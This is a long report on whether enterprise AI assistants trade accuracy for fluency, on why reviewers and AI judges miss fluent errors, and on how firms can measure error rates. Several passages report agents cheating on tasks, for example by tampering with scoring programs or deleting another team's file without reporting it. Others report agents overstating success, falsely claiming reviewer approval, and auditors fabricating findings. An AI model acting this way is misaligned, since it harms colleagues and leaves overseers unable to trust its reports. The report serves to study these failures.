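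Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. The score is the share of criteria met, so it does not mean that 65% of the tasks succeeded or that 35% of the statements were false. They add that the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

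One failure was close to a textbook fluent error. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text each could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the write-up would have been misled about the models, and would have had to check the settings to see the mistake.

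Other failures were easy to see. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic in Epoch's style and gave it many examples, the model included so much information that the chart was hard to read. It did well enough on simple charts that Epoch dropped them from the test and now partly automates making them.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round in November with newer models, which Epoch again graded by hand. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

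On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the main findings. The reliance on first attempts is particularly relevant to enterprise use because a model's first draft is in finished prose, without the gaps and reminders that people often leave in theirs. A colleague may therefore assume that someone has already checked it.

That habit may save time and lower quality, but Epoch did not test this by also making the models check and revise their work. The two rounds do allow a rough comparison of versions. The score for Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% to 82%, and the score for OpenAI's stayed at 65%. If the tasks and grading were similar enough, neither result suggests a trade of accuracy for fluency. However, the scores average many criteria, so better design or clearer writing could still mask a rise in factual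 errors.

AI agents have improved at freelance work too, from a lower base. The Remote Labor Index gives them real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. When the index began, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so the models alone do not account for the gain. The index measures whether a client would accept the work, and a client may accept a report with an undetected error.

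### Agents that cheat and agents that overstate their success

Many firms now let AI agents take actions as well as answer questions, for example by editing files or running software. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan published the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

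Cheating here means taking a shortcut that appears to complete the task without doing it properly. The forms described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) include tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

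| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures measure cheating, not errors. An assistant can fluently misstate the hotel limit without taking an improper shortcut, and an agent can cheat without making a false statement, for example by deleting another team's file and openly saying so. The two problems overlap when an agent takes a shortcut and then describes the job as done. A model can also do well on one measure and less well on another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test but trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's tasks.

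The scenarios are artificial, and Gray Swan compared different models rather than two settings of one model, so the table cannot show that any supplier traded honesty for speed. But the gap of nearly 55 percentage points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon gives firms a reason to test before switching, even between models from the same supplier.

False reports of success are closer to the main concern for enterprise assistants, and they have been found in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used programming agents, some from a public collection and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. A similar share contained severe cases of evading oversight, such as falsely claiming that a reviewing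 agent had approved a change.

In one session, an agent was updating a set of software tests. It could not get one of them to work, so it deleted it. Its reasoning recorded the deletion, but its summary to the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. Because the error was in the reporting, a user could have caught it by comparing the summary with the list of changed files.

Zhang's figure is more useful to a firm than a laboratory rate because it comes from real work, though programmers who share their sessions publicly may not be typical. It counts only severe cases and so excludes milder exaggeration. The study did not test whether a model update had made such cases more common. A firm with its own logs could check this by applying the same definition to sessions from before and after a change of model.

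### Are hallucinations a small part of the problem?

Some vendors argue that businesses worry too much about false answers. *The State of Enterprise AI Failures: 2026*, a report by the company ChatSee, states that hallucinations make up less than 10% of failures. Ellison, writing for the news site Forkast, says the report analyzes more than 10,000 failures that ChatSee observed in enterprise AI between 2023 and 2026. As firms replace simple chatbots with agents, which are software that carries out tasks, Ellison writes that the main problem has moved from what models write to what agents do.

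The shift towards agents is real, and the evidence from Gray Swan and Transluce supports taking it seriously. But the 10% is a share of recorded failures, so it can't be used as an error rate without knowing how many questions went well. The share can also fall while hallucinations stay as common as before, because firms deploy more agents and those agents fail in new ways.

A larger problem is that the collection includes only failures that someone noticed. Suppose a firm's systems stall 1,000 times and give 1,000 fluent wrong answers, and staff notice every stalled task but only a tenth of the wrong answers. Wrong answers will then make up 9% of the 1,100 recorded failures, although they were half of all failures. ChatSee's figure could therefore mean that hallucinations are rare, or that they are common and mostly go unnoticed. The figure also depends on how ChatSee sorted its cases. If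 an agent misreads a refund policy and pays out too much, one analyst might record a hallucination and another a failed workflow.

ChatSee is a vendor and may gain customers if firms see agents as the greater danger. The opposite view also has a commercial backer in Testlio, a software testing company that considers inaccuracy and hallucination a more immediate threat to businesses than bias, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Its chief revenue officer told the outlet that the most dangerous failures are those "you can't see". This is a good reason to distrust counts of observed failures, including those by testing companies.

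The law firm Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* claims that some of the newest models make more errors even as they become more fluent. If so, the industry as a whole would be trading accuracy for fluency. But GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so errors have not risen with every release.

Field studies therefore give strong evidence that fluent errors occur, but little evidence that assistants trade accuracy for fluency. The two best-designed studies, the trial with law students and the study of support workers, both had a comparison group, but their results differ on whether working faster lowers quality. Neither tested whether an update made an existing assistant wrong more often, which is what most firms need to know.

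<!-- Note for the editor: the supplied pages did not cover several items the remit asks for. The following come from general knowledge and need a check before publication: Moffatt v. Air Canada; the Deloitte reports in Australia and Canada; the ASIC summary trial; Careless Whisper and the Associated Press report; Generative AI at Work; AI-Powered Lawyering; the Vals AI test; and, for Magesh et al., the definition of hallucination, the Ginsburg example, the 65% and 60% figures and the answer lengths. The ChatSee report itself was not available, only Forkast's account of it. -->

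## Why do users, reviewers and AI judges miss fluent errors?

A firm usually judges its assistant by user reports, reviewer corrections and an AI judge's scores. Each of these misses some errors, and the share missed depends partly on how the answers read. If that share stayed constant, a rise in errors would still show in the figures. Because it can vary, a change can make the assistant wrong more often while its recorded quality holds steady or improves.

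### Why easy reading feels like truth

"Processing fluency" is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in a statement. It describes the reader's experience, not the text, but smooth, well-organised text is normally easier to take in.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easy-to-read ones more often, even though the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

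Wording has a similar effect. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) took unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and replaced a word to remove the rhyme while keeping the meaning. People rated the rhyming versions more accurate. The effect shrank when the researchers told them to separate the claim from its poetic quality.

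The usual explanation is that people judge whether a statement is true partly by how easy it is to take in, which is reasonable in daily life. Familiar statements are easier to take in, and a statement someone has met many times is more likely to be true than one just made up. This cue fails with a language model, which can write an invented hotel limit as smoothly as a real one. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* that repeating a false statement made it seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer.

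These experiments used single sentences, and participants had little at stake and no way to check them. The results help explain why an employee might believe a fluent error, but they don't show how often an accountant who can check the ledger would believe one.

### Longer and surer answers

The best evidence on AI answers comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence, a probability that participants never saw.

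The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when the models explained themselves in their normal style. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model and type of question | Readers' confidence | Model's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
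| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 59% | 78% |

The models had usable information about their own reliability, and very little of it reached the reader.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Some opened with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and they were long, short or gave no reasons. The researchers spread these versions evenly across the questions, so the wording did not indicate whether an answer was right. Readers still trusted answers more when they sounded surer or were longer. The extra length did not help them spot errors. They told right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements of about nine words, a difference too small to mean much.

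An update that lengthens an assistant's answers or removes its expressions of doubt could therefore raise users' trust without making any answer better. But when Steyvers and colleagues kept only answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers judged the answers' reliability considerably more accurately.

However, participants did not choose better answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model had been right in 39%. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better. A warning helps most when the user can look up the travel policy or ask a colleague. The models are old, so these percentages may not hold for those of late 2026.

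An answer's references and formatting can mislead judges, as its length can. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges. The invented references in the Deloitte reports would have had the same effect on a reader who did not look them up.

People also follow wrong answers to questions they might have worked out for themselves. *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making*, a web summary of research for managers, describes an experiment at the Wharton business school in which 1,372 people followed faulty AI answers about 80% of the time. That figure is second-hand, and the rate must depend on the difficulty of the questions and the consequences of a mistake.

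A thumbs-up mostly records whether an answer convinced the user. Users sometimes learn later that an answer was wrong, as Jake Moffatt did when Air Canada refused the refund. But an employee whose taxi claim is rejected three weeks after the conversation will probably complain to the expenses team, and the people who run the assistant may never hear about the error.

### How much do professional reviewers catch?

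Many workers who use AI check its output for errors only some of the time. In a 2026 survey by Resume Now, a company that sells résumé software, 40% of workers said they reviewed AI output every time. Another 18% said they usually trusted it as it was, and 17% said they reviewed it only when something seemed off. Reviewing only when something seems off does little to catch fluent errors, because they read like correct text.

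Planted errors provide a stricter test because the researchers know how many there are to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. The physicians caught false statements and omissions at similar rates.

Editing records from ordinary work show how much reviewers change, but not how much they miss. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports editing data for 960 notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched, though the untouched notes may have been correct. Note quality is less likely to explain the differences between physicians, whose average share of words changed ranged from 1.9%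 to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects their specialties, but a firm that counts corrections may also be measuring its reviewers' habits.

Careful reading takes time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live trial in which physicians could start from GPT-4 drafts when answering patients. They spent longer reading than their colleagues, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies. In the examples, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits, so they seem to have checked the drafts.

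Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a model from the theory of search to work out how long a reviewer ought to check. Suppose a draft contains an error that takes κ minutes to find on average. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

The first minutes find the most and later ones progressively less. Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *R* the minutes needed to repair one now, and *c* the minutes it costs if it slips through. The reviewer who wants to lose the least time overall should check for

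V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

and should not check at all if *q* is below q†. In Lijo's example an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but costs 600 if it escapes, so q† is about 0.85%. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the best check lasts nearly nine minutes. A reviewer who believes that only 0.5% are wrong will follow the same reasoning, skip the check, and let every error through.

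This suggests that fluency could lower detection. Reviewers may expect fewer errors in a polished draft and so spend less time looking for them, even if the error rate is unchanged. Lijo did not test whether polish has this effect, but the results on length and confident wording make it plausible.

The formula also implies that when drafts are wrong more often than q†, a well-informed reviewer lets errors through at the rate q†, however error-prone the drafts are. A more accurate assistant whose error rate is still above q† therefore shortens the review without reducing the errors that escape. Fewer errors escape when they are quicker to find, for instance because each figure links to the exact line of its source. The model assumes that each draft has at most one important error and that the reviewer knows the error rate, which few reviewers do.

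Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer checking briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafts' error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. This is clean evidence of cause and effect, but the test covered only one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, and people may respond differently.

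Lijo's evidence about people is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. On a task the researchers had chosen because the AI handled it badly, consultants with AI finished faster than those without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Over-trust would produce this pattern, but so would low stakes, since a wrong answer in an experiment doesn't lose a client. The published data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

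### How the log improves while the harm grows

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. They log 30 errors, and the other 20 reach people who rely on the answers. The firm then adopts a version that writes more smoothly, and reviewers now catch only 40%. The table adds a case in which the new version also makes more errors.

| | Wrong answers | Share caught | Logged | Passed on |
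|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Smoother, equally accurate | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| Smoother, less accurate | 75 | 40% | 30 | 45 |

In the second row, the recorded error rate falls from 3% to 2% while the number of errors that get through rises by half. The assistant is wrong as often as before and only the review has become worse, so this is not yet a silent trade. The third row does show a silent trade, because the true error rate has risen from 5% to 7.5%. More than twice as many errors get through as at the start, but the log still shows 30 errors.

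The recorded error rate is the actual error rate multiplied by the share of errors caught. If that share falls from 60% to 40%, the actual rate can rise by half before the recorded rate increases.

Reviewers may also log fewer hours. If errors take five minutes to find on average, Lijo's formula gives 4.6 minutes of checking per answer to catch 60% of them and 2.6 minutes to catch 40%. If shorter checks explain the whole drop from 60% to 40%, the firm saves about 34 hours per 1,000 answers, and a manager sees lower costs and no more errors than before.

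The figures are invented, and no study has measured how many more errors professionals miss at work when only the prose is smoother. But the figures are plausible, because evaluators in the flawed experiment by Wen and colleagues rejected far fewer wrong answers after the model was trained for approval.

Surveys indicate that AI errors get past review. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that more than six in ten financial services professionals believe an AI-generated error has reached work for clients. In *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, Gaetano (2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the firm. Neither survey gives an error rate, and both leave out errors that nobody noticed or suspected.

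### What raises an AI judge's score

An AI judge can grade every answer at little cost and without fatigue, but its scores depend on features unrelated to truth. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) compiles rough estimates of the size of these biases from earlier research, along with the usual corrections.

| What the judge favours | Rough size | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| The answer in a particular position, first or second | 5–15% | Randomise the order |
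| The longer answer | 10–20% | Adjust scores for length |
| Output from its own model family | 10–25% | Use a judge from another family |
| A confident tone, even when the answer is wrong | Varies | Score against explicit criteria |

The ranges are too broad to apply to any particular judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked down padding but still rewarded more complete answers. The other three, two Gemini models and a Llama model, tended to reward length regardless of content. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that, for judges that also assess images, lengthening an answer without changing its meaning affected verdicts more than swapping the order of the answers did.

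Randomising the order is the most dependable of the four corrections. If each version of an assistant appears first equally often, the advantage from position cancels out over many comparisons, though single verdicts can still be wrong.

Adjusting for length also partly works. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) used a statistical model to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and a ranking based on users' votes from 0.94 to 0.98. But users' votes measure approval, and users favour long answers too, so the result does not show that the judge became better at spotting errors. If a judge already marks down padding, the adjustment could also penalise answers that are longer because they are complete.

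A judge model's preference for its own output is harder to establish. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may rate its own text higher because the text is better. Using a judge from another model family removes the suspicion of self-preference, but that judge may also favor long, confident answers.

Explicit criteria help a judge resist the influence of tone only if the judge can establish the facts. A criterion such as "the notice period is correct" does not help a judge that does not know the notice period. A firm can measure its own judge's weakness with a method like the one in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which changes one feature of an answer, such as its emotional tone or the amount of specific detail, and checks whether the verdict changes. The test uses 500 pairs of answers for each bias and, except when testing length itself,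 excludes pairs in which one answer is more than twice as long as the other. The same approach would work with contract summaries rewritten to sound more certain while stating the same facts.

Omissions have resisted correction so far. A judge can compare each sentence of a summary with the contract, but a missing break clause leaves no sentence to compare. The summary can be perfectly grounded and still cost the firm a year's rent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tried five kinds of remedy on AI-written clinical notes:

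- changing what the judge checks
- changing the form of its answer
- taking several votes
- rewording the instructions
- letting software optimise the instructions

Each remedy changed how readily the judge flagged a note, but none made it usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues also missed most omissions, but no more often than they missed false statements.

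### Managers who check one AI with another

Using a second AI is the obvious way to help when people cannot keep up with the volume of AI output. Barry (2025), in *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, reported that some organisations had begun using AI models to check other models, and quoted a Gartner analyst who said that AI makes mistakes faster than people can catch them. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, described the same practice among British business leaders.

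The article draws on a survey by the research company GWI, in which the leaders reported their own experiences. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Financial losses followed for 26%, and 35% had received customer complaints. These reports are a good reason to check AI output, but we cannot tell from them whether checking with a second AI prevented any bad decisions. That would require comparing leaders who did it with leaders who did not.

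Tests with planted errors show more about what such a check can find, though most use scientific papers rather than office documents. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest, which ran on open models, caught fewer than 5% of even the most blatant. The best system caught only 27% in *ProReviewer* (2026), where each of 115 papers contained one altered finding, result or conclusion. In some of the failures, a system had identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review.

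AI judges can also miss more errors when they check many documents at once. In a small test, *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI auditor caught 50% of the planted errors in single documents and 60% in small batches, but 2.8% in large batches. The auditor gave no warning that it had not processed everything, and it reported errors that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel", so a manager would have received what looked like a full audit. Absurd insertions were easier to find (75%) than sentences whose meaning the researchers had reversed (50%). Reversed sentences are closer to the errors a firm should worry about, because they still read normally.

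A second checker helps more when it misses different errors from the first. Consider again the 50 wrong answers, with two checkers that each catch 60% of them. Together they miss 8 if their misses are unrelated, but 20 if they miss the same ones, which is no better than using one checker. Litvak found that the systems' findings overlapped only in part, and pooling them raised the total from 71 to 93. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions.

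Pooling also adds up the false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. When most answers are right, false alarms can outnumber the real errors caught. A judge that catches 60% of the 50 wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the 950 right ones will produce 30 real findings and about 48 false ones. Someone has to review all 78 and may start to dismiss them. A shared blind spot is worse because it raises no alarm. If retrieval gives both models last year's travel policy, the second will confirm the first one's outdated hotel limit.

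### When checking works

Both people and AI judges can catch fluent errors well under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewers were professional transcriptionists who had a defined job and could listen to the dictation, unlike a busy manager who reads a finished summary without opening the contract. If a hospital's software deletes the audio, reviewers can't check the notes against it.

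AI judges also benefit from having a reference answer. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-4o compare short trivia answers with the known answers, and its verdicts agreed with human scoring on 97% of 336 questions. GPT-4o only had to recognise whether two short phrases meant the same thing. Judging a long answer about parental leave without a reference answer is much harder.

A judge can also be useful without catching everything, provided that people verify what it flags. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published AI research. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and did better on mathematics and formulas than on running text or cross-references. It is therefore a good way to find errors that a person would have missed, but a paper with no flags may still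 contain errors. The 60 papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each, so the share of false alarms would be higher in a set of mostly correct answers.

Good review takes time. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, 1,000 notes take 75 hours, and a firm that allows much less time should expect its reviewers to skim.

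<!-- Note for the editor: the following come from general knowledge and need a check before publication: Reber and Schwarz (1999); McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000); Fazio and colleagues (2015); Dubois and colleagues (2024) and its two correlations; and the detail that professional transcriptionists with access to the dictation did the review behind the 63.6% and 7.8% figures. The Wharton figure rests on a weak second-hand page; the original study should replace it. -->

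## How can a firm measure the trade in live use?

User reports, reviewers' corrections and AI judges' scores all leave out the errors that nobody caught. To learn how often its assistant is wrong, a firm needs experts to check a random sample of answers, including those that drew no complaint. The sample reflects real questions, but these change from month to month. A reference set keeps the questions fixed, so it can show what a new version changed, though only for the questions it contains. The procedure below therefore uses both.

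| Step | When | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Log the model version, settings and retrieved documents | Every answer | What had changed before errors rose |
| Check a random sample of live answers, claim by claim | Every month or quarter | The error rate on real questions |
| Score fluency, speed and coverage separately | On the same answers | Whether they held while errors rose |
| Run the reference set on the old and new versions | Every change | What the change did to the error rate |
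| Ask planted questions that the documents can't answer | With the reference set | Whether the assistant guesses more |
| Compare the AI judge with experts | Every version | Whether the judge still catches as many errors |

### Log what produced each answer

Besides the prompt and the retrieved fragments, the log should record the exact model version (not just the product name), the reasoning effort and, if the firm uses a router, which model answered. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanity's First Exam* that Gemini 3.5 Flash disappeared while they were preparing their tests, and that requests for it went to its successor. A firm can't rerun a model version that has disappeared, so it needs to have saved that version's answers beforehand.

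Logs can also show that a comparison was unequal. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), who work for the vendor CustomGPT.ai, compared its product with two rivals. They saw in the logs only afterwards that both rivals, but not their own product, had received an instruction to decline unsupported questions. Trial runs had already exposed a fault in the abstention-detection software that would have counted every "I don't know" as wrong.

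### Draw a random sample, with extra high-stakes questions

Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions a month, and 1,000 of them concern high-stakes matters such as dismissal or sick pay. A simple random sample of 1,000 answers would include only about 100 of these. The firm can instead check 500 answers from each group and weight the results by the groups' real sizes. If it finds 10 errors among the routine answers (2%) and 50 among the high-stakes ones (10%), the overall error rate is

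0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

Without weighting, 60 errors in 1,000 checks would have given an error rate of 6%. The extra high-stakes checks narrow the 95% margin of error for that group from about 5.9 percentage points to 2.6. The overall margin widens only from 1.0 to 1.1 points.

Weighting also matters for comparisons over time. If a round of redundancies doubles the share of high-stakes questions to 20%, the overall rate rises to 3.6% even though the assistant has not changed. The firm should weight both periods to the same mix of questions before comparing them.

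Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Software gives popular and risky items a higher chance of selection, then weights each item by the inverse of that chance. A language model labels the sample, and Pinterest checks its labels against those of human experts. When the rate jumps, staff relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the rise is real. The same sampling arithmetic applies to an assistant that answers questions about travel policy, although that task differs from content moderation.

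### Check each claim

Suppose the assistant writes, "Yes, you can claim a taxi after ten at night, up to €60, if you submit the receipt within 30 days." The checker splits this into claims about the hour, the limit, the receipt and the deadline, and compares each with the firm's current policy. To catch omissions, the checker also needs a short list of points a correct answer must include, such as a rule that staff may take a taxi only when no train is running.

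*Wnuan* (2026), a study of question answering over a company's private documents, separately scores correctness, completeness, support from the evidence and unsupported facts. But its main measure counts partly correct answers as acceptable. A firm looking for a silent trade should not rely on such a measure, because an update could turn many fully correct answers into partly correct ones without changing the score.

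The firm also has to decide whether to count wrong claims or wrong answers. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. The table shows results on the data protection questions for two systems that used the same search method. A hallucinated claim here is one that the evidence contradicts or does not support.

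| Model | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |

GPT-5 did more than twice as well when errors were counted per claim. But its answers were longer, so a reader was just as likely to receive one with a hallucinated claim. An update that adds claims to each answer can lower the error rate per claim while increasing the share of answers that contain an error. If an old version makes five claims per answer and gets 2% of them wrong, about 9.6% of its answers contain an error, assuming that errors occur independently. A new version that makes 15 claims per answer and gets 1% of them wrong has an error in about 14% of its answers.

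The better main measure is therefore the share of answers with at least one wrong claim that matters to the user. The firm should record unsupported claims separately, since many of them may be true. When Das and colleagues counted only claims that the evidence contradicted, the share of affected GPT-5 answers fell from 20.1% to 10.7%.

### Why a grounded answer can be wrong

Many evaluation tools calculate groundedness automatically. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for business assistants, calls it faithfulness and defines it as

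groundedness = claims that the retrieved documents support ÷ all claims in the answer

This measure does not cover documents that the search failed to find. Suppose one page of the travel policy allows taxis after 10 p.m., and a later amendment limits them to nights without trains. If the search finds only the first page, the assistant can repeat it accurately and score 100%, but the employee's taxi claim will still be rejected.

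In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) measured how little groundedness changes when evidence is missing. They put 250 medical research questions to the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and changed only the search method. Their "context recall" score measures how much of the necessary information the search found.

| Search method | Context recall | Groundedness |
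|---|---|---|
| Closest matches in meaning | 0.887 | 0.897 |
| Closest matches, re-ranked by a second model | 0.852 | 0.902 |
| Varied passages, to avoid repetition | 0.775 | 0.893 |
| No documents | 0 | 0.978 |

Recall fell by 11 points between the first and third methods, but groundedness hardly changed. Groundedness was highest when the model received no documents at all, because the scoring software had nothing that could contradict the answer. GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge, and none of the measures compared the answers with known correct ones. The experiment therefore shows that groundedness can hardly change when evidence is lost, but it does not show how many more answers were wrong as a result.

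Experts should check answers against the firm's full, current documents, and use groundedness to find the cause of an error. If the retrieved text doesn't support a wrong claim, the model probably made it up or misread its source. If the text does support it, the search missed a document or found an outdated one. *AuditKIT* (2026), a set of evaluation tools, includes checks for these search problems that need no AI judge. They test whether the search returned all the necessary evidence, whether the documents were current on the relevant date, and whether the user was allowed to see them.

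### Score fluency separately

A single quality score can hide a trade of accuracy for fluency, because better writing can offset worse facts. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trade in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a study motivated by aircraft maintenance. Their method lets a model put text in quotation brackets only if the same words appear in the retrieved documents. With this method, answers were exactly right more often, but scores on measures geared to fluency fell somewhat. An average of the two kinds of score might have shown no change.

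Automatic scores that compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer cannot replace fact-checking. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, found that leading models without added constraints generally scored better on such measures, but did so by using knowledge from training rather than the retrieved documents.

To score fluency, a firm can show readers an answer from the old version and one from the new version to the same question, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which is clearer and more complete. With 400 pairs, the share preferring the new version has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Different people should check the facts, since text that is easy to read also tends to seem true. The firm can take response times, answer lengths and coverage from the log.

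### Rerun the reference set after every change

The questions should come from live traffic where possible. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the search assistant of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which can use a language model to expand a question before searching. Tests with AI-written questions implied that more than 90% of questions needed this slow, costly step, compared with 27.8% of real users' questions, which were often just a few keywords. A firm that tests only with neat, complete sentences may likewise misjudge how an update affects its staff.

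Running both versions on the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 500 questions wrong (4%) and the new one gets 30 wrong (6%). If each version had answered different questions, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). But if both answered the same questions, and the new version fixed 3 of the old errors and introduced 13 others, only those 16 questions matter. A split of 13 to 3 or worse, in either direction, would occur only about 2% of the time if the versions were equally accurate. This is McNemar's test, which *Wnuan* uses to compare versions of an enterprise assistant.

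The firm should also run the old version twice and compare the two sets of answers. If 12 questions change from right to wrong or back without an update, the 16 changes above are much weaker evidence. To correct for this, the firm can ask each question several times.

### Repeated tries and close variants

Kelly and colleagues, at Google, measured how much models' answers vary on questions that people would expect them to get right every time. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries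 each, or 16 times out of 16.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The table shows four leading models at low reasoning effort and at the highest effort tested.

| Model | One try, high effort | One try, low effort | All 16 tries, high effort | All 16 tries, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 94.9% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
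| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 96.9% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
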